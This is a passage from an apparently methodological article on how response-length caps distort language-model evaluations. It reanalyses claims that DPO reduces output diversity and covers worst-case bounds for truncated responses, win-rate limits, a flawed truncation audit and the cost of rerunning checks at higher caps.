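| Training so far | Zephyr: single-cluster rate | Zephyr: mean clusters | Tulu 3: single-cluster rate | Tulu 3: mean clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 9.28 | 0.0% | 9.46 |
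| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Tulu 3's last stage also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so its last row doesn't isolate DPO.

The case against DPO is based on the single-cluster rate for Zephyr, which rose from three questions to eight. Measured by the mean number of clusters, supervised fine-tuning and DPO reduced Zephyr's variety by about the same amount. In Tulu 3, fine-tuning reduced variety and the last stage restored most of what was lost. Liu cites this last change as statistically significant support for the claim about DPO (p = 0.008), although it is an increase in variety.

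Liu does not report rerunning either comparison at a longer cap. If a 200-token cap reduced Zephyr's single-cluster rate as much as it reduced Qwen3-14B's, only two of the eight questions would remain, too few to tell the stages apart.

The closest experiment to a rerun capped responses at 100 tokens and measured token entropy, the model's uncertainty about each next word. In the Zephyr models, token entropy fell from 1.175 to 1.055 after fine-tuning and to 0.776 after DPO. DPO therefore had the larger effect on token entropy, but this measure comes from a single response per question, so it doesn't show how much ten responses differ.

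Karouzos and colleagues found that the stage responsible for the loss of diversity depends on the training data. In the Instruct version of Olmo 3, diversity on TruthfulQA was 0.327 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.158 after DPO, which fits Liu's account. In the Think version, fine-tuning reduced diversity more than DPO did, leaving it at 0.119 before DPO lowered it to 0.074. The researchers link the early loss to fine-tuning data that came from only two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered much of the lost diversity when it was fine-tuned on examples from a wider range of sources.

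### The larger test at 200 tokens

Liu also reports a test on 200 questions, in which raising the cap from 40 to 200 tokens lowered the single-cluster rate from 79% to 33.5%. The paper presents this as a larger replication of the 50-question test, but the second test used a different model and a different clustering method, which groups responses whose embeddings have an average similarity of at least 0.85.

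| Model | Questions | Cap (tokens) | Clustering | Single-cluster rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 790 | 40 | Word pairs | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 790 | 40 | Embeddings | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 200 | Apparently 40 | Word pairs | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 50 | Not stated | Embeddings | 78.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 200 | 200 | Embeddings | 33.5% |

Liu doesn't name the model in the first two rows, but its results on the first 200 questions exactly match those reported elsewhere for Qwen3-14B.

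The 79% appears to come from Qwen3-14B on all 790 questions, so it isn't a baseline for Mistral on 200 questions. Liu also labels the figure a 40-token result in one table and a 100-token result in another. The fall to 33.5% therefore reflects a different model, a different set of questions and probably a different token limit.

The fourth row is a better starting point because it uses the same model and the same kind of clustering. If its cap was 40 tokens, the longer cap lowered Mistral's rate from 78% to 33.5%. At a looser threshold of 0.80, the rate fell from 94% to 61.5%, but at a stricter threshold of 0.90, it was 14% in both tests. The effect of the cap would then depend heavily on how similar two responses must be to count as the same.

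Liu contrasts the 33.5% with the earlier 8% and concludes that the effect persists at scale. The clustering method more likely explains the difference, since clustering by word pairs gave Mistral a rate of only 1.0%, even though the cap was apparently shorter. The abstract compares the 33.5% with 0% for the base model, but Liu's base-model rates all come from word pairs. Without a base-model rate from embeddings, there is no way to tell how much of the 33.5% is repetition caused by alignment and how much is similarity that any responses to the same question would have.

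A third clustering method, which groups two responses only if a small language model judges that each implies the other, found a single cluster even less often. With the 40-token cap, it did so for 6% to 9% of 200 questions, compared with 28.5% for word pairs. Liu thinks this method separates too many paraphrases. Truncation could add to the problem by cutting off one of two responses with the same content before it reaches a detail that the other includes.

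### Whether repetition hides uncertainty

Liu's broader claim is that repetition makes sampling-based uncertainty almost useless. One common measure is semantic entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × log(p)

Here p is the share of responses in each cluster. The entropy is 0 if all ten responses share a cluster and about 2.30 if each has its own. To test whether high entropy signals a mistake, Liu uses the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

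On questions with a single cluster, every entropy is zero and the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the cap, but the cap affects how many questions have only one cluster. In the 50-question test of Qwen3-14B, that number fell from 16 to 4 as the cap rose to 200 tokens, and mean semantic entropy rose from 0.676 to 1.929. The higher entropy may not predict mistakes any better, because some of the increase comes from varied wording.

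Clustering responses by implication gave an AUROC of 0.501 to 0.512 for Qwen3-14B at 40 tokens. In a later test at 200 tokens, it gave 0.639, and word pairs scored almost as well, at 0.625. Liu emphasizes that the more elaborate clustering added little and takes this as further evidence that repetitive responses are the bottleneck. But both scores are well above 0.5, so the claim that sampling-based methods perform near chance doesn't hold in this test.

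The later test used a different model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, so the longer cap may not explain the improvement. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, since the 95% interval for the earlier score from an implication model of the same size ran from 0.421 to 0.593. The change of model could account for much of the improvement. Mistral already averaged 7.87 word-pair clusters in the earlier comparison, against 3.58 for Qwen3-14B, so its responses varied enough to carry some signal without a longer cap. Liu doesn't report this AUROC for Mistral at 40 tokens or for Qwen3-14B at 200, and either result would help separate the two explanations.

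## How to test whether a result depends on the cap

A researcher who has compared two methods at a short cap can learn a good deal from the saved responses. The first checks below use only these responses, and the last one requires generating some new text.

### Record how each response ended

Verma recommends reporting every score with the cap, the distribution of response lengths (the median and some high percentiles), the share of responses that reached the cap, and the conditions that make the software stop generating. For reasoning models, Verma also counts the tokens of the trace and the answer separately. A comparison needs these figures for each method, because an average over both can hide that the cap cuts off one method's responses far more often than the other's.

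Recorded stop reasons are a more reliable measure of truncation than response lengths. *InstructReplay* (2026) sampled 9,600 responses from each of three small models with a cap of 512 tokens. The 90th percentile of length was 512 for all three, which shows only that at least a tenth of each model's responses were that long. According to the stop reasons, the cap cut off 41% of the responses from two of the models and 34% from the third. A few other responses ended naturally at exactly 512 tokens, and a count based on length would have wrongly included them.

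The stop reason doesn't show whether a response needed more room or was stuck in a loop. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* used a simple test on the 31 of 45,000 responses that reached a cap of 65,536 tokens. In 25 of them, the last 4,096 tokens were a single sequence of at most 2,048 tokens, repeated exactly. The test checks only the end of a response, so there may be much sound work before the loop. It is also of little use at a cap of 128 tokens, because a model has hardly had room to repeat itself.

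Verma suggests choosing the cap in advance by raising it on a separate set of prompts until the truncation rate is near zero and the score is within a preset distance of its plateau. Doing this for every trained model is safest, because training can lengthen responses, as GRPO did in Chaudhry's experiments. A small pilot can also miss truncation. The true rate could still be about 6% if none of 50 responses reaches the cap, or about 1.5% if none of 200 does.

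### Work out the worst case

If truncated responses score zero, a method's reported score is the lowest it could get with more room. The highest is the reported score plus the truncation rate, which assumes that every truncated response would have been right. For the gap between methods A and B, this gives:

lowest gap = observed gap − B's truncation rate

highest gap = observed gap + A's truncation rate

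The formulas assume that a higher cap leaves finished responses unchanged. If the scoring rule gave credit to some truncated responses, the researcher should first rescore all truncated responses as zero and recalculate the gap.

Chaudhry used these limits to check GRPO's lead over RFT on the ordinary test set. The rows for the harder set come from applying the same formulas to Chaudhry's published rates.

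| Training problems | Test set | Observed lead (points) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Ordinary | 8.4 | 6.0 | 11.4 |
| Mixed | Ordinary | 9.2 | 7.2 | 17.9 |
| Curated | Ordinary | 10.9 | 7.8 | 18.4 |
| Easy | Harder | 8.3 | −2.2 | 34.5 |
| Mixed | Harder | 3.5 | −8.7 | 51.0 |
| Curated | Harder | 3.0 | −11.8 | 37.8 |

With curated problems, the cap cut off 3.1% of RFT's responses on the ordinary set, so GRPO's lead there could not fall below 10.9 − 3.1 = 7.8 points. On the harder set, all three ranges include zero, and the widest is for mixed problems, where the cap cut off nearly half of GRPO's responses. When Chaudhry doubled the cap for the models trained on curated problems, both new leads were within these ranges.

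The range narrows if we assume that truncated responses, had they been allowed to finish, would have been right no more often than the finished ones. This is probably true, since truncated responses tend to come from harder problems. GRPO's lead on the harder set after training on mixed problems then lies between −0.3 and 31.4 points, so RFT could be ahead by at most 0.3 points.

These limits don't include sampling error, as *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about preferences, notes about its own. In one of Chaudhry's smaller results, repeating RFT three times raised accuracy by 3.2 points, and the gain was still 0.1 points in the worst case for truncation. But running the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy on that test by up to 2.3 points, so the gain is less secure than its lower limit suggests.

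*Ask, Relax, or Act?* also reports accuracy in a format worth copying. For one set of 4,320 tasks, it gives 85.36% on complete responses, 83.54% with truncated responses counted as wrong, and 85.67% with them counted as right. These figures show that truncation, which affected only 92 responses, hardly changes the result there. Social scientists report similar ranges when participants quit an experiment. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) does so for a test of debunking conversations.

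#### Limits on a win rate

A win rate is harder to pin down, because truncating either response leaves the outcome of the pair open:

lowest win rate = share of pairs with two complete responses × A's win rate on those pairs

highest win rate = lowest win rate + share of pairs with at least one truncated response

In the earlier hypothetical comparison of a strict and a lenient judge, only 32% of pairs had two complete responses, and A won 60% of those pairs. With a higher cap, A could win all or none of the other 68%, so its overall win rate could be anywhere from 19% to 87%.

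Even modest truncation can leave the winner in doubt. If method A wins 60% of the complete pairs, it is certain to stay ahead only if fewer than one pair in six contains a truncated response. At 57%, about the highest win rate in the main results of Kanai and colleagues, the limit is about one in eight. If two methods each have 10% of their responses cut off, independently of each other, 19% of their pairs are affected, which exceeds both limits.

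*Ask, Relax, or Act?* had the same difficulty with scores that depend on several responses at once. The token limit cut off only 2.1% of its full set of 8,640 responses, but these affected 144 groups of six tasks, or 10% of all groups if the groups don't overlap.

If a judge grades responses from 1 to 10, each truncated response could have received any grade on that scale had it been completed. When 10% of responses are truncated, the highest and lowest possible average grades therefore differ by 0.9 points, which is often more than the difference between two methods.

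### Why dropping truncated responses favors easy prompts

Some researchers leave truncated responses out of the score instead of counting them as wrong, but this removes many of the hard prompts. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles about who is lying, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. Before further training, the cap cut off 90% of responses to hard puzzles and 25% of responses to easy ones.

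Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard puzzles with those truncation rates. About 88% of the finished responses would be to easy puzzles. If the model could solve 90% of the easy puzzles and 30% of the hard ones without a cap, it would score 60% on the whole test without a cap but about 83% on the finished responses. The second figure assumes that truncation is unrelated to correctness within each level of difficulty.

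Excluding truncated responses also leaves the two methods scored on different prompts, because each is cut off on different ones. A researcher can fix this by keeping only the prompts that both methods answered within the cap. Those are mostly easy prompts, though, so the comparison can't establish which method is better on the rest.

Counting cut-off responses as wrong can greatly lower a model's measured accuracy. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) had GPT-5 add binary numbers of various lengths at medium reasoning effort. The model ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of its responses, depending on the format of the numbers, and most often at intermediate lengths. The researchers counted these responses as wrong and report that excluding them would have raised accuracy at intermediate lengths by up to 58 percentage points.

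Leaving out truncated responses instead of scoring them zero raises accuracy by the truncation rate times the accuracy of the finished responses. A rise of 58 points therefore means that at least 58% of the responses at that length were truncated. Accuracy there was at most 42% with truncated responses counted as wrong and at least 58% without them, so this choice could decide whether GPT-5 appeared to succeed or fail. It didn't affect the paper's conclusion about GPT-5, which depended on reaching 90% accuracy at the greatest length.

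Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, provide a rare comparison between excluding unfinished attempts and raising the cap. They gave Qwen3.8-27B 100 hard programming problems, five times each. With a cap of 128,000 tokens, it succeeded in 66.8% of attempts. Excluding the 35 attempts that produced no code raised this to 71.8%, but with a cap of 250,000 tokens the model succeeded in 70.0%. Exclusion therefore overestimated the gain from the higher cap, although some responses were still unfinished at 250,000 tokens and a few of those might have succeeded with a higher cap.

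### An audit that measures exclusion

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, use a formula to check whether truncation has distorted a score. They tested nine models on refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look suspicious, following precise instructions and resisting pressure to agree with a false claim. For each of the 36 combinations of model and task, they calculated:

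audit value = truncation rate × difference in pass rate between truncated and finished responses

They treat the size of this value as an upper limit on how much truncation could have shifted the pass rate, and flag anything of 0.04 or more. Only one combination exceeded that threshold, so they conclude that the cap did not bias their results.

However, the formula measures something else. Because the overall score is a weighted average of the two groups' scores:

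score of finished responses − overall score = truncation rate × (score of finished responses − score of truncated responses)

The right-hand side is the audit value with its sign reversed. It equals the change in the score if the researcher dropped the truncated responses, which may differ from the change if those responses could continue.

*LexKairos* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions involving time, illustrates the difference. Qwen3.5-9B was right on 74.10% of the responses it finished, but 22.78% of its responses were cut off and scored zero, so its overall accuracy was 57.22%. The gap of 16.88 points equals the share of responses cut off multiplied by the accuracy on finished ones. With a higher cap, the score could have been anywhere from 57.22% to 80.00%.

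The audit value can therefore be small even when the pass rate is very uncertain. On harmful requests, the cap cut off 14.0% of the responses from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and these passed 12 points less often than the finished ones. The audit value is only 0.017, but without the cap the truncated responses could in principle all have passed or all have failed, so the overall pass rate could fall anywhere in a 14-point range. If truncated and finished responses pass equally often, the audit value is zero even when the cap cuts off half of all responses.

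The audit can also exaggerate the problem. Refusals are usually short, so the model was probably complying in most truncated responses to harmful requests. A higher cap would rarely turn these into refusals. Wang and colleagues attribute the truncation in the flagged case, Qwen3-30B-A3B on harmful requests, to endless strings of accent marks, which a higher cap would not have stopped.

The truncation rates are better evidence for their conclusion. In 28 of the 36 combinations, the rate was below 4%, so the text cut off by the cap could not have changed the pass rate by more than 4 points. Seven others passed the audit with truncation rates of 8.6% to 14.0%, but the audit does not rule out a larger shift for them.

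### Score the openings of longer responses

The most informative check is to generate responses once with a high cap, save them, and score them after truncating them to several shorter lengths. One run can then provide a score for any cap up to the highest, and the text differs only in where it stops.

Gao and colleagues got their 128,000-token result this way, by cutting the responses from the 250,000-token run. They used the model's own tokenizer because a character count would have been only approximate. They counted the reasoning trace and the answer together, as in the original limit, and then extracted and tested the code again. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* cut its responses from 65,536 to 32,768 tokens. At the lower limit, two of its three models would have lost 2 and 5 correct answers, and the third would have lost none.

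The openings can also show that a high truncation rate is harmless. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored the first 40, 128 and 256 tokens of the same responses. The number of truncated responses changed with the length, but the number of correct ones did not, probably because the answers were short and came early. In another test, two Gemma models reached a 256-token cap on 117 of 120 questions, but in 103 cases they had already given the complete correct answer. A worst-case calculation from those truncation rates would have been far too pessimistic.

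#### When an opening equals a real short run

Cutting a long response at a lower cap gives the same result as running the method with that cap if the method writes one token at a time and nothing in the process depends on the cap. Ordinary generation meets both conditions, but Gao and colleagues note that some services offer a separate setting that tells the model its token budget. A model with that information might write differently, so cutting its long responses can't replace running it with a lower cap.

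With greedy decoding, a separate short run should produce exactly the same text as the opening of the long response. When Chaudhry regenerated 1,396 responses on the same machine, all of them matched the originals. On a different machine, the outcome changed on 6% to 10% of problems, so two separate runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the cap. Scoring the openings of the long responses avoids this noise. With random sampling, a separate short run would produce different text, but the scores would agree on average.

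For best-of-n, the researcher has to save all n candidates, cut each one to the cap being tested and have the reward model choose again. Diffusion models and search methods such as ETS need a separate run at each cap, because the length setting affects how they generate text. Testing the effect of the cap used during training requires retraining the model.

A researcher who has only short responses can extend the truncated ones by feeding each back to the model with its prompt, so that the model continues from where it stopped. Finished responses need no further work. The researcher can also generate new responses to the prompts whose responses were truncated. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* recovered 515 of 577 responses in its last round of retries. New attempts should have a higher cap. Because sampling is random, retrying at the same cap gives these prompts a second chance that other prompts don't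 get, and it keeps whichever attempts happen to be short.

### What a 200-prompt check costs

To check whether a win rate measured at a cap of 128 tokens holds at 2,048, a researcher could run both methods on 200 randomly chosen prompts at the higher cap. This would produce 400 responses, or 200,000 tokens if they average 500 tokens each.

At the speed Kanai and colleagues measured on a 40 GB card, a batch of 32 responses takes 0.06 seconds per token position. The 400 responses fill 13 batches, which take about 27 minutes even if every batch contains a response that runs to the cap, or somewhat longer because later tokens are slower. For a model like Llama-3-8B, the stored keys and values take up to 8 GiB per batch, which fits on the card alongside the model's weights.

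Judging the responses may cost more than generating them. Testing five caps on 200 prompts, with each pair of responses judged in both orders, requires 2,000 verdicts. If each verdict takes 1,300 input tokens (300 for the instructions and question, and 500 for each of the two responses) and 200 output tokens, the total is 2.6 million input tokens and 0.4 million output tokens. The table uses the prices that Gao and colleagues listed in August and September 2026.

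| Judge | Price per million tokens (in, out) | Cost for five caps | Cost for two caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | $0.20, $1.20 | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | $2, $12 | $10 | $4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10, $50 | $46 | $18 |

The input estimate is slightly high because the shorter openings use fewer tokens, but a judge that reasons at length before giving its verdict would cost more.

The check is much more expensive for models that reason at length. In the study by Gao and colleagues, one pass of Qwen3.8-27B over 100 programming problems cost $18.95 with a cap of 128,000 tokens and $26.95 with a cap of 250,000. Running two such models on 200 problems would cost about $108 at the higher cap. That may still be small compared with the cost of training. In Chaudhry's study, evaluation took about 21 of the 212 GPU-hours spent on the trained models and controls, so doubling the evaluation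 time would have added about a tenth to the total.

Two hundred prompts are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. The standard error of a single win rate is about 3.5 points. For the change in win rate between two caps, it is approximately:

√(share of prompts whose verdict changes ÷ number of prompts)

If the verdict changes on 20% of prompts, the standard error is about 3.2 points. Chance would be unlikely to explain a fall from 57% to 47%, but it could explain a fall of 3 points. If the main question is whether the ranking holds, testing more prompts at fewer caps is better. Judging 500 prompts at two caps uses the same 2,000 verdicts and reduces the standard error to 2 points, although generating the responses takes two and a half times as long.
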